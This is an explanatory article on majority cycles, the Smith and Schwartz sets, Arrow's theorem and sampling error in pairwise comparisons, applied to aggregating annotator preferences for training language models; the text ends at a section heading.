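# Choosing among options when majority preferences are cyclic: the Smith set and random tie-breaking

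## Majority comparisons and how they become cyclic

Social choice theory is the study of how a group turns its members' differing preferences into one decision. It is usually applied to elections and committee votes, but AI developers face the same problem when the people judging a model's replies disagree. One of the oldest procedures in the field is pairwise majority voting, in which the group compares the options two at a time and the majority decides each pair. With two options, this is an ordinary vote. With three or more, majority preferences can form a cycle, so that most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. Whichever of the three the group then picks, a majority prefers another. Proposals for choosing in this situation go back more than two centuries. Some select a single option by a fixed rule, and others use a random draw.

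An option is anything the group can choose, and a voter is anyone whose comparisons count, such as a citizen, a committee member, or an annotator whom a company pays to judge a chatbot's replies. Each voter has a ranking of the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* defines a ranking as complete (of any two options, one stands above the other) and transitive (if X is above Y and Y is above Z, then X is above Z). One option beats another if more voters rank it above the other than below it. The margin is the difference between the two shares of voters in percentage points, so a 65 to 35 result has a margin of 30. An option that beats every other option is a Condorcet winner, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician who argued in 1785 that such an option should win.

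### Three consistent voters

There may be no such option. The smallest example needs three voters and three options:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B. Voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C. Voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, although a sensible person who preferred A to B and B to C would also prefer A to C. The result is a majority cycle, a chain of majority preferences that returns to its start.

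The majority preference is circular even though none of the three voters has made a mistake or has a circular preference. This happens because a different pair of voters makes up each majority. Each voter is on the winning side in two comparisons and the losing side in one, and each loses a different comparison.

Condorcet's own example was less tidy. Barnett's *The French Connection*, a teaching text built on the original sources, translates the first cycle in his 1785 essay, which has 60 voters. Of these, 23 put A first, and all of them put B above C. Another 19 put B first, and 17 of those put C above A. The remaining 18 put C first, and 10 of those put A above B. A therefore beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25. Condorcet also counted the possible patterns of majority verdicts. Three options make three pairs, and each pair can go either way, so there are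 eight patterns. Six are rankings, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction.

Cycles did not much trouble Condorcet. According to Young (1990), in *Condorcet's theory of voting*, he believed that one choice is objectively best for society and that voters sometimes misjudge which. On that view, a cycle results from voters' errors, and the sensible response is to use their votes to estimate the right answer. Condorcet therefore proposed discarding the verdicts with the smallest majorities, since those were the most likely to be wrong. This reasoning no longer holds where voters simply want different things. If three friends rank three restaurants as in the table above, no restaurant is objectively correct. Disputes over how an AI model should behave seem to involve both errors and differing preferences. People can be wrong about which reply will keep a patient safe, and they can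 also differ, without error, about how much a model should defer to an adult's own judgement.

### A medication question

Suppose a user asks a model whether to stop taking a prescribed medication, and its developer has to choose among four behaviours:

- **A**: give the relevant information and advise seeing a doctor
- **B**: ask questions about the user's situation first
- **C**: give the information without advice
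- **D**: refuse to answer

One hundred voters rank them. The vote counts are a standard teaching example in voting theory, and the medical story is only an illustration.

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | D | A | B | C |
| 35 | B | C | A | D |
| 25 | C | A | B | D |

The 40 people might want caution and, if the model must answer, want a doctor involved. The 35 might want the model to engage with the person's circumstances and find stock advice nearly as unhelpful as refusal. The 25 might want a straight answer, with advice attached if necessary, and see questions as delay.

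Four options make six pairs. The next table gives the result of each, with the winner named first.

| Pair | Voters for the winner | Voters for the loser | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| B against C | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| C against A | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| A against D | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| B against D | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| C against D | 60 | 40 | 20 |

The first three rows form a majority cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. With D removed, the ballots match the earlier three-voter example, with groups of 40, 35 and 25 voters in place of single voters.

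More people rank D, refusal, first than rank any other behaviour first, so plurality rule, which counts only first choices, would select it. Yet D loses all three of its comparisons by 60 to 40, because everyone who does not rank it first ranks it last. Voting theorists call an option that loses every comparison a Condorcet loser. A is nobody's first choice, but it beats two of its three rivals. A, B and C together form the Smith set, the smallest group of options each of which beats everything outside the group.

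The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that majority preferences never cycle if the options can be placed along a single line, say from most to least cautious, so that every voter likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite on either side. Of any three options on such a line, the middle one is nobody's worst. In the medication example, the group of 40 ranks C worst of the three, the group of 35 ranks A worst, and the group of 25 ranks B worst, so none of the three can be the middle option and no such line exists. That is roughly what one would expect when voters weigh caution, attention to the individual and directness all at once.

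A cycle also gives whoever sets the order of the votes power over the result. Suppose the developer runs the comparisons as a knockout among A, B and C. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A. If C meets A first, C wins and then loses to B. Each behaviour therefore wins the knockout under one of the three schedules, even though the ballots are the same.

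### A cycle is not a tie

A cycle is different from a tie, although people often call it a "cyclic tie" and call the procedures for resolving it tie-breaking. In a tie, equal numbers of voters prefer each of two options, so one more voter can decide between them. In the medication example, every comparison has a clear majority, but the majorities conflict. To break the cycle at its weakest point, 11 of the 60 voters who prefer C to A would have to change their minds. If 11 of the group of 35 swapped those two options and left the rest of their rankings alone, A would beat C by 51 to 49 and become the Condorcet winner. Surveying a thousand people with preferences in the same proportions would produce the same cycle.

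A coin flip seems fair when two options are exactly tied, because there is no majority preference for it to override. In a cycle, a majority prefers some other option to whichever one is drawn, so a random draw needs a different defence.

### Two requirements, both silent in a cycle

Most people who accept majority rule accept some version of two requirements. Majority consistency requires a voting rule to choose any option that more than half of the voters rank first. Condorcet consistency requires it to choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

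The second implies the first. Suppose more than half of the voters rank X first. Those voters all prefer X to every other option, so X wins every majority comparison and is the Condorcet winner. A rule that always chooses the Condorcet winner therefore chooses X.

The words "more than half" matter because, with 50 voters ranking X first and 50 ranking Y first, "at least half" would require a rule to choose both. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) applies both requirements to the training of language models, but its formal definition of majority consistency uses "at least half".

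Neither requirement is trivial. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with five voters and three colours: two rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Blue is the first choice of a majority. Now score each colour by its average share of support in comparisons with the others, which is its Borda score, after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda. Red gets 100 per cent against green and 40 per cent against blue, for an average of 70. Blue gets 60 per cent against each, for an average of 60. The Borda rule chooses red. (Barnett states that a majority's first choice always wins under Borda's method, and this example shows that it does not.)

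A voting rule can satisfy majority consistency without always choosing the Condorcet winner. Plurality rule satisfies majority consistency because an option that more than half of voters rank first must have the most first choices. But Condorcet devised a case with 81 voters in which X is the Condorcet winner, beating Y by 41 to 40 and Z by 60 to 21, and plurality rule chooses Y because 39 voters rank Y first and only 31 rank X first.

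The mathematician Donald Saari uses the same 81 ballots to make the best argument against Condorcet consistency. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, 30 of the voters form a balanced cycle, with ten voters for each of its three rankings, and another three form a balanced cycle in the opposite direction. Saari argues that such groups favour no option and should cancel out. Without them, 48 voters remain, of whom 28 prefer Y to X and 20 prefer X to Y. Saari concludes that Y should win and that X's one-vote victory was an artefact of the cycles.

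The weak point is cancelling the cycles, because 20 of the 30 voters in the larger cycle prefer X to Y. Setting them aside discounts that preference because of where they rank Z. Anyone who thinks a contest between two options should depend only on how people compare those two would reject this, though someone who thinks a full ranking carries more information than its separate pairs may accept it. No compromise is available, since Balinski and Laraki proved that no Condorcet-consistent rule ignores balanced cycles in every case.

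In the medication example, no option is the first choice of more than 50 voters and none beats all the others, so neither requirement rules anything out. Even choosing the worst option would satisfy both. For example, a rule that picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the option with the most first choices, is Condorcet consistent. On these ballots it picks D, which loses to every other option.

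### What Arrow's theorem adds

One might hope that the fault lies with pairwise voting and that a cleverer procedure would avoid it. Kenneth Arrow closed off much of that hope in 1951, in work he did as a graduate student. He asked for a procedure that turns individual rankings into a group ranking, and he imposed conditions that look mild one by one. The modern list in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) has five:

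- The procedure handles every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Its output is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, so does the group.
- There is no dictator, meaning no one person whose every strict preference automatically becomes the group's.
- The group's preference between X and Y depends only on how individuals compare X and Y.

By Arrow's theorem, no procedure meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Pairwise majority voting fails only the second. Borda's method always yields a ranking but fails the fifth, because moving a third option up or down the ballots can reverse the order of the other two.

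The economist James Buchanan objected early on to the condition that rules out cycles, complaining that Arrow was asking a group to have the kind of coherence that only a person can have. Arrow later gave a more practical defence, that if the group's preferences form a ranking, its choice does not depend on the path it took to get there. Without a ranking, the choice can depend on the path, as the three knockout schedules above show. Relaxing the condition a little does not help much. Allan Gibbard examined procedures whose strict preferences are transitive but whose ties need not be, and found that keeping Arrow's other conditions leaves only oligarchies, in which each member of some fixed set of people can veto any strict preference of the whole group.

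The theorem applies only to procedures that take rankings as input, with no information about how strongly anyone feels, and produce a ranking as output. A group that needs only a decision can do without a ranking. For example, it can use a lottery, which assigns a probability to each option, and draw the outcome according to those probabilities. The lottery's support is the set of options with a probability above zero. A lottery that gives A and B a probability of one half each has A and B as its support. Choosing A outright is the special case in which A has probability one.

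Lotteries suit the three-voter cycle. Each option has one first place, one second and one third, and each wins one comparison and loses one by the same margin. A rule that treats voters alike and options alike has no basis for choosing one option, but a lottery that gives each a one-third chance treats them equally. Lotteries also suit language models that sample their replies, since these models already give each possible reply some probability. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue from a similar three-person cycle that a model should spread its answers evenly, and that standard training would probably make it favour one by accident. Their example is perfectly symmetrical, but in the medication example the margins around the cycle are 30, 50 and 20 points, so symmetry alone doesn't determine what the probabilities should be.

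## Measuring the majorities and checking that a cycle is real

The medication example began with 100 complete rankings, so every margin was known exactly. A developer usually has less information, perhaps from a few hundred annotators who stand in for millions of users and each judge only some of the pairs. A cycle in such data may reflect what the users want, or it may be an accident of who answered.

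### Building the table

Majorities are easiest to measure from full rankings. A ranking of n options shows a voter's preference on all n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 pairs for ten options, and the table counts the voters on each side of every pair, as in the medication example. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in their survey of the field, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that developers often break rankings into pairwise labels like this. They add that the feedback used to train a language model covers only a few of the possible comparisons.

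When each person judges only a few pairs, the way the pairs are assigned can create a false cycle. Suppose patients, who all rank C over A over B, judge A against B and C against A, while doctors, who all rank B over C over A, judge B against C. In the table, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If everyone had judged every pair, the larger group's ranking would have prevailed and there would have been no cycle. Assigning pairs to people at random removes this bias. With six options or fewer, there are at most 15 pairs, so it is often practical to ask everyone about all of them.

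When a voter has no preference between two options, the usual convention, which Halpern and colleagues also give, is to count half a vote for each. If 40% of voters prefer X, 30% prefer Y and 30% are indifferent, X wins by 55% to 45%, a margin of 10 points. Excluding the indifferent voters would make it 57% to 43%, a margin of 14 points. The same option wins either way, so this choice can't change the Smith set, but it matters for any method that uses the sizes of the margins.

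The order in which options appear can also sway a verdict. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, had six vision-language models choose between pairs of images, then swapped the images' positions. Depending on the model, in 44 to 87 per cent of cases it chose the same position again instead of the same image. For human voters, a simple precaution is to randomise which option comes first. A model judge can compare each pair in both orders, and the two results can be averaged. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that averaging both orders, instead of picking one at random, cut circular verdicts by 17 to 44 per cent for GPT-4-Turbo, the stronger of their two judges.

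If nobody has compared a pair, it is safer to leave the entry blank and work out the Smith set under each possible result. If the set changes, someone needs to ask voters about that pair. Filling the gap with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score and predicts each vote share from the difference between two scores, assumes that there is no cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, when there are no ties, a set of scores can reproduce every majority verdict if and only if the verdicts contain no cycle. In the medication example, A beats B by 65 to 35 and B beats C by 75 to 25. From those two results, the model predicts that 85 per cent of voters prefer A to C, but the true figure is 40 per cent.

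Weighting can matter even more than missing data. If cautious users make up 40 per cent of the medication panel but 52 per cent of the population, weighting the panel to match turns D, refusal, from the option that loses every comparison into the Condorcet winner. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) compared versions of a small language model trained on different sets of annotators. A version trained on a panel built by sortition (the lottery method that citizens' assemblies use to pick members) had an average support of 58 per cent against the other versions, while the version trained on the full pool had 46 per cent. Weighting reduces precision somewhat, though. If half the sample counts 1.5 times and the other half 0.5 times, 100 voters give about as much information as 80 unweighted ones.

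### How sampling error produces false cycles

If a share p of n randomly chosen voters prefers X to Y, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the share in the whole population is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The product p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, so the interval extends at most 0.98/√n on either side. If 60 per cent of the sample prefers X, the interval must extend less than 10 points on either side to exclude 50 per cent, which takes about 96 voters. If 52 per cent prefers X, it must extend less than 2 points, which takes about 2,400.

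Those sample sizes are enough if the observed share is 60 or 52 per cent, but they are too small for planning a study. If the true share is 60 per cent, a sample of 96 will show less than 60 about half the time and so fail to exclude 50. An 80 per cent chance of excluding 50 requires about 194 judgements.

If the 100 voters in the medication example are a random sample of users, the comparisons that came out 60 to 40 have intervals from 50.4 to 69.6 per cent, which only just exclude a tie. One of those comparisons is C's win over A, on which the cycle depends. If the 100 are everyone entitled to decide, there is no sampling error and the cycle is real.

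To see how a false cycle arises, suppose that the population prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, each by 52 to 48. A separate batch of 101 people judges each pair. Each batch has about a 65.6 per cent chance of reporting the true majority and a 34.4 per cent chance of reporting the opposite. The table shows a cycle if only the A–C batch is wrong, or if only the A–C batch is right:

(0.656 × 0.656 × 0.344) + (0.344 × 0.344 × 0.656) ≈ 0.23

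So almost a quarter of such studies would find a cycle where none exists. With 2,401 people for each pair, the figure falls to about 2 per cent. A small sample will also often show a ranking when there is a real cycle, if one of the majorities in the cycle is narrow.

Testing more sets of three options for cycles raises the chance of finding a false one. Ten options contain 120 such sets, so even a test that seldom errs on a single set will probably find at least one false cycle. An analyst who reports a cycle found this way should also say how many sets they tested.

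### Resampling the voters

The bootstrap, a standard statistical method, shows how secure the Smith set is more directly than an interval for each pair does. With 100 voters, each repetition draws 100 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then rebuilds the table and finds its Smith set. After a thousand or more repetitions, the report should give the share in which each option falls in the Smith set. Each draw should keep all of a voter's judgements together, because one person's answers are related to each other.

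For the medication ballots, the binomial distribution gives the frequencies without simulation. A, B and C form the Smith set in about 97 per cent of resamples. In 1.7 per cent, the group that ranks refusal first exceeds 50 voters, and D is the set's only member. In another 1 per cent, that group has exactly 50 voters, and the resulting ties put all four options in the set. A, B and C therefore each appear about 98 per cent of the time and D about 3 per cent, so a developer could reasonably act on the result.

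These frequencies measure how much the Smith set depends on which people from this pool took part, not the probability that an option belongs in the population's Smith set. If the pool is unrepresentative, every resample will be too. Resampling also adds noise, so when several pairs are nearly tied, it tends to produce cycles and exaggerate the size of the set. Researchers more often bootstrap scores than Smith sets. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, for example, gives intervals from 1,000 resamples for each version's Borda score and Copeland score, which depends on the comparisons the version wins. The same resamples could supply the Smith-set frequencies with almost no extra computation.

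### Choosing the next comparison

A fixed plan makes as many comparisons for a pair that splits 90 to 10 as for one that splits 52 to 48. Machine-learning researchers study a more efficient approach called dueling bandits. An algorithm picks two options, gets one noisy verdict, and uses all the verdicts so far to pick the next pair. A typical algorithm keeps a confidence interval around each estimated share and compares only pairs that are still undecided and could change the answer.

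Many of the early algorithms look for a Condorcet winner and assume that one exists, so they are poorly suited to a cycle. When the aim is to find the Smith set, the medication example shows how to allocate judgements. Once D has clearly lost to A, B and C, the set can contain only those three. Most of the remaining judgements should then compare C with A, because C's win over A is the weakest link in the cycle.

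The ordinary 95 per cent interval is calculated for a sample size fixed in advance. Someone who checks after every answer and stops as soon as the interval excludes 50 per cent will be wrong more than 5 per cent of the time. Dueling-bandit algorithms generally use wider intervals to allow for this.

Xu and colleagues tried a related idea for ranking language models. On a leaderboard of 20, comparing a new model with every other model takes 19 matches. Their method, borrowed from Swiss-style chess tournaments, takes five. It picks each opponent using the models' current Bradley–Terry scores, and the final rankings were almost as good as those from a full tournament. But the method relies on the models having an order, so checking a suspected cycle still requires comparing every pair in it.

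### What random rankings predict

The standard theoretical benchmark is impartial culture, a model in which each voter picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. With three options there are six rankings, so three voters can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. Twelve of these, or 5.6 per cent, produce a cycle. As the number of voters grows, the rate rises to a limit of about 8.8 per cent.

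The limit follows from the correlation between each voter's pairwise preferences. In four of the six rankings, B is first or last, so the voter prefers both A and C to B, or B to both. In the other two, B is in the middle, so the voter prefers A to B and B to C, or the reverse. The correlation between preferring A to B and preferring B to C is therefore (2 − 4)/6 = −1/3, and the same holds for the other pairs of steps in the cycle. With many voters, the three margins (A over B, B over C and C over A) behave like normal variables with that correlation. The majorities form a cycle when all three margins have the same sign, which has probability 1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3), or about 0.088.

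If different people judge each pair and the options are evenly matched, the three answers are unrelated and the chance of a cycle is 1/4. Separate comparisons can therefore produce almost three times as many false cycles as full rankings, which is a good reason to collect rankings where possible.

Cycles become more common as the number of options grows, but not every cycle removes the Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which the first beats the second by 51 to 49, the second beats the third by 51 to 49, and the third beats the first by 54 to 46. The fourth response beats all three, so it is the Condorcet winner, and the cycle among the others doesn't affect the choice. With five random voters and four options, 21.1 per cent of tables contain a cycle but only 13.9 per cent have no Condorcet winner, so about a third of the tables with a cycle still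 have one. Anyone checking real data should therefore look for an option that beats all the others before checking for cycles among the rest.

Liu and colleagues prove that, under impartial culture with three or more voters, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. With n responses, the probability is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. This is because more responses provide more chances for a cycle. For example, 300 responses can be divided into 100 separate groups of three. With three voters, each group has a 5.6 per cent chance of forming a cycle, so the chance that no group forms one is 0.944¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3 per cent.

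With three voters, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of responses, so quadrupling the responses halves it. *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture* (Berchenko and Liu, 2026) proves a stronger result for any fixed odd number of voters (at least three). As the number of responses grows, the probability that the Smith set includes all of them, and therefore rules none out, approaches 1.

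Liu and colleagues extend their cycle result beyond impartial culture to the Luce model, in which each response has a weight and voters tend to rank heavier responses higher. The weights must stay within fixed bounds as the number of responses grows. This partly answers the complaint that random rankings are unrealistic. But under the Luce model, a voter prefers response i to response j with probability equal to i's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, so the heavier response always wins in a large enough population. If the weights all differ, the population's majorities form a ranking, and any cycle in a small panel is sampling error that a big enough panel would remove. The theorem shows that a panel of fixed size judging ever more responses will almost certainly produce cycles, but it doesn't show that the public's preferences are cyclic.

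### Cycles in real elections

Political elections have far fewer cycles than the benchmark predicts. Among 189 ranked elections in the United States from 2004 to 2022, researchers initially found one cycle, in a 2021 race for a Minneapolis City Council seat. A second was later found in a 2022 Oakland school board race, where one candidate in the cycle beat another by 11,370 votes to 11,322. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) reports that the elections in its database almost always chose the Condorcet winner. A likely reason, according to the University of Chicago Center for Effective Government, is that voters in partisan elections largely line up from left to right. This is roughly the condition under which Duncan Black showed that cycles can't occur.

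Other kinds of vote produce a Condorcet winner less often. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers sports competitions and city rankings as well as ordinary votes. It reports a Condorcet winner in 86 per cent of its elections overall but in only 37 per cent of the city rankings. In another 28 per cent of the city rankings, the cause was a tie and not a cycle, since some option tied with at least one rival and lost to none.

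The best evidence on panel size comes from online polls. Andrew Myers, who runs a free voting service, analysed 10,354 non-political polls on it. He found cycles in 17 per cent of those with at least 10 votes, 2.1 per cent of those with at least 100, and 1.2 per cent of those with at least 300. Impartial culture predicts that cycles become slightly more common as voters are added. In these polls they became much rarer, which is what one would expect if most cycles in small polls are accidents. (Polls that attract hundreds of voters may also differ in other ways, such as having an obvious favourite.)

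### Cycles among annotators and model judges

The most useful recent figures on annotators come from Zhu and colleagues. Two panels of five professional designers ranked the work of four image generators on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts for each criterion. The share of prompts with a cycle anywhere in the table ranged from 6.2 to 15.0 per cent. To get comparable rates, Zhu and colleagues also drew groups of five people and four items from three older datasets.

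| Five people ranking four items | Tables with a cycle |
|---|---|
| Random rankings | 21.1% |
| Films (MovieLens) | 14.6% |
| Graphic design (average of nine criteria) | 11.7% |
| Sushi | 10.7% |
| Photo-style AI images (HPSv2) | 6.0% |

Real people produced cycles at roughly half the random rate or less in three of the four cases, and at about two-thirds of that rate for films. These figures count cycles lower down as well as cycles at the top, so the share of tables without a Condorcet winner is probably smaller.

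It is also unclear how many of the cycles are real, because nearly half of the designers' comparisons split 3 to 2. If the five designers are a sample of designers in general, a 3 to 2 result is compatible with true support for the winning option of about 15 to 95 per cent. Zhu and colleagues think the best explanation is a weak shared ranking obscured by individual noise, in which case most of the cycles would disappear with a larger panel.

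Zhu and colleagues' further claim that the low rates rule out factions with different tastes seems too strong. Two factions with exactly opposite rankings never produce a cycle, since the larger one wins every comparison. A cycle requires at least three kinds of voter in the right proportions, as in the medication example. Also, only four of the nine criteria had rates significantly below the random rate. The data are evidence against widespread cycles, but voters could still disagree substantially in ways that a developer might care about.

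Circular verdicts from a model judge come from one judge contradicting itself, not from a conflict among majorities. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare three models' answers to the same instruction. Its verdicts were circular for 4.0 to 8.5 per cent of instructions, depending on how closely matched the models were. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the figure was 21 to 23 per cent, not far below the 25 per cent that coin flips would give. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a rate of 2 per cent for labels from GPT-4o and likewise finds the stronger judge more consistent. All these judges are now old, and current models may well be more consistent. But even a perfectly consistent judge would give only its own ranking, which is not evidence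 of whether human majorities cycle.

Some evaluators treat performance measures as the voters, and how often they find cycles depends heavily on the set-up. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) searched 20 sets of three measures in each of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and found at least one cycle in 51 subjects. The measures included speed and output length as well as accuracy. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) found no cycles among four models on a single dataset of 253 items, where one model was clearly the best.

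Random rankings seem to describe annotators better when the options are similar. When one response is clearly worse, people agree about it, and the random-ranking benchmark badly overstates the number of cycles. But responses sampled from the same model may be so close in quality that preferences among them are nearly random. Xu and colleagues saw this pattern in GPT-4-Turbo, whose verdicts were circular most often when the three models it compared were closest in ability. Cycles among near-equal responses will therefore be common in training data, but their margins will often be only a few points, so a developer would need thousands of judgements per pair to know whether they are real.

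## Finding the Smith set and narrowing it

Cyclic majority preferences don't settle which option to choose, but they can still rule some options out. In the medication example, they rule out D (refusal), which loses to each of the other three. The Smith set extends this reasoning to any number of options.

### Dominating sets

A non-empty set of options is dominating if every option in it beats every option outside it. The set of all options is always dominating, because nothing lies outside it. The Smith set is the smallest dominating set.

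There is only one smallest dominating set because, given any two dominating sets, one must contain the other. Suppose X and Y are dominating sets and neither contains the other. Then X has a member x that is not in Y, and Y has a member y that is not in X. Since X is dominating, x beats y, and since Y is dominating, y beats x. Both can't be true. Dominating sets are therefore nested, and a finite list of options has a smallest one. The medication example has two dominating sets, the full list and {A, B, C}.

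Brandt and Lederer (2021), in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*, credit the Smith set to Good in 1971, Smith in 1973, Sen in 1977 and Schwartz in 1986, and each man's work is associated with a name for the set. Benjamin Ward had already described it in 1961. In his paper, John H. Smith required only that a voting rule rank the members of any dominating set above the options outside it. Peter Fishburn narrowed this to the smallest such set in 1977 and named the principle after Smith.

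Brandt and Lederer also define the Smith set using chains. An option belongs to the set if it can reach every other option through a chain in which each option beats or ties the next. A loses to C but can reach it in two steps, because A beats B and B beats C. D doesn't beat or tie any option, so it can't reach any of them.

The two definitions agree. An outsider loses to every member of the Smith set, so no chain that starts outside can enter it. Conversely, if a member x couldn't reach some options, each of those options would have to beat everything x can reach, since otherwise x could reach it too. The unreachable options would then form a dominating set without x, which is impossible because every dominating set contains the whole Smith set.

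Repeatedly finding and removing the Smith set sorts all the options into layers. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) restates a theorem of Liu and colleagues that, without ties, this sorting is unique and each layer is either a single option or a cycle. A layer can't have exactly two options, since one would beat the other. If a regulator forbids everything in the top layer, for example, a developer can choose from the next one.

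### Computing the set

The simplest method gives each option a Copeland score, which is one point for every win plus half a point for every tie. It then ranks the options from highest to lowest score and takes the shortest initial segment whose members all beat every option after it.

This works because every dominating set comes first in the list. Suppose there are n options and a dominating set has k members. Each member beats the n − k outsiders, so it scores at least n − k. Each outsider loses to all k members, so it scores at most n − k − 1. A member and an outsider therefore never tie, so the order of options with equal scores makes no difference.

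In the medication example, A, B and C have two wins each and D has none.

| Initial segment | Does every member beat everything after it? |
|---|---|
| A | No, C beats A |
| A, B | No, C beats A |
| A, B, C | Yes, all three beat D |

Electowiki's *Smith set* has a longer example with seven options, relabeled here as P, Q, R, S, T, U and V. Each option beats every later one, except that R beats P, S beats R, and S ties with T. Their scores, in order, are 5, 5, 4, 3.5, 2.5, 1 and 0. The segment has to extend past P and Q because R beats P, past R because S beats R, and past S because S only ties with T. P, Q, R, S and T all beat U and V, so those five are the Smith set.

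For a few options, the arithmetic takes moments, and most of the work is collecting the comparisons. A thousand candidate responses make 499,500 pairs. *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (2016) shows that if the Smith set is known beforehand to have at most some small number of members, the number of comparisons needed for n options grows roughly as n log n instead of n². Few developers will know this in advance, and it may well be false when the responses are close in quality.

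### Ties and the Schwartz set

The Smith set's chains can include ties as well as wins. The Schwartz set, named after the political theorist Thomas Schwartz, uses only chains of wins. An option belongs to the Schwartz set if it can reach, by a chain of wins, every option that can reach it by such a chain.

Suppose 10 of the 35 voters who rank B first swap C and A, so that C and A tie at 50 to 50. A still beats B, and B still beats C. The Smith set remains {A, B, C} because C reaches A through the tie, but the Schwartz set contains only A, which no option beats. In the seven-option example, the Schwartz set leaves out T, which is in the Smith set only because it ties with S.

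The two sets are identical when there are no ties. Shi and colleagues assume there are no ties and observe that an odd number of annotators guarantees this. That is true if every annotator judges every pair and always has a preference, but if annotators may answer "no difference", a panel of any size can produce a tie.

The Schwartz set's result is appealing in the 50 to 50 case, since nothing beats A, but Brandt and Lederer reject the Schwartz set because it breaks some mild consistency requirements. It also handles uncertainty badly. Suppose the 100 medication voters are a sample, and the developer records a pair as tied unless the result excludes an even split with 99 per cent confidence. All four 60 to 40 results then become ties, leaving only A's win over B and B's win over C. The Smith set grows to include all four behaviours, which fairly reflects how little the developer knows at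 that standard of proof. The Schwartz set becomes {A, D}, losing B and C and regaining refusal (D), which lost every comparison in the sample. Replacing a win with a tie can only add chains of wins and ties, so it never removes an option from the Smith set. A shortlist should get longer when the evidence gets weaker, which favours the Smith set when the majorities are estimates.

### What the set guarantees

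If there is a Condorcet winner, it forms a dominating set on its own, so it is the only member of the Smith set. A Condorcet loser, such as D, is never a member, because the other options together form a dominating set.

The Smith set also extends majority consistency from single options to groups. If more than half of the voters rank every option in a group above every option outside it, the group is dominating and contains the Smith set. Majority consistency is the case where the group has one member. In the medication example, 60 voters rank A, B and C above D, which is enough to exclude D.

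Removing options from outside the Smith set doesn't change the set. Its members still beat every outsider that remains. If a smaller set within it now dominated, that set would also have dominated before the removal, because every member of the Smith set beats the removed options. This is impossible, since the Smith set is the smallest dominating set.

A related requirement, which voting theorists call independence of Smith-dominated alternatives, is that removing an option outside the Smith set should not change the winner. A rule can fail this requirement even if it always picks from the Smith set. Suppose a developer chooses the member of the Smith set {A, B, C} with the most first places. With D (refusal) on the ballot, B has 35, C has 25 and A has none, so B wins. Without D, the 40 voters who ranked it first have A at the top, so A wins. Deleting every option outside the Smith set from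 the ballots before applying the rule prevents this.

This protection applies only to options that lose to every member of the set. A new option that beats or ties with any member joins the set, and may cause other options to join too.

### Options that everyone rejects

The Smith set can include an option that every single voter ranks below some other option. Three voters and four options are enough:

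| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c | d |
| 2 | d | a | b | c |
| 3 | c | d | a | b |

All three voters prefer a to b. By two votes to one, a also beats c, b beats c, c beats d, and d beats both a and b. Since a beats b, b beats c, c beats d, and d beats a, the four options form a cycle, and the Smith set contains all of them. It therefore includes b, which is Pareto-dominated because every voter prefers a. *Range results for some social choice correspondences* (2017) makes the same point with a similar four-option cycle.

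The medication example goes wrong in a similar way if the developer adds one more option. Let E be a long questionnaire that covers the same ground as B, asking questions first. The 40 voters who want caution place E just above C, the 35 who want engagement place it second, after B, and the 25 who want a straight answer place it last. Everyone prefers B to E, but E beats C by 75 to 25, so E joins the Smith set. D beats E by 65 to 35, so D joins as well, which puts refusal back on the shortlist.

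Brandt and Lederer consider this the Smith set's main disadvantage, but a tolerable one, because unanimous preferences are rare with many voters and most real elections have a Condorcet winner. The first reason is weaker for annotation, where panels are often tiny. If rankings are random, three annotators all agree on a given pair a quarter of the time, and five all agree a sixteenth of the time.

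One repair, which Brandt and Lederer attribute to Bordes, is to delete every Pareto-dominated option first and then find the Smith set of the rest. This removes b from the three-voter example, leaving {a, c, d}, and E from the medication example, leaving {A, B, C}. Its weakness is that it depends on unanimity. If one of the 100 medication voters preferred E to B, E and D would both stay.

### McKelvey's theorem and free-text responses

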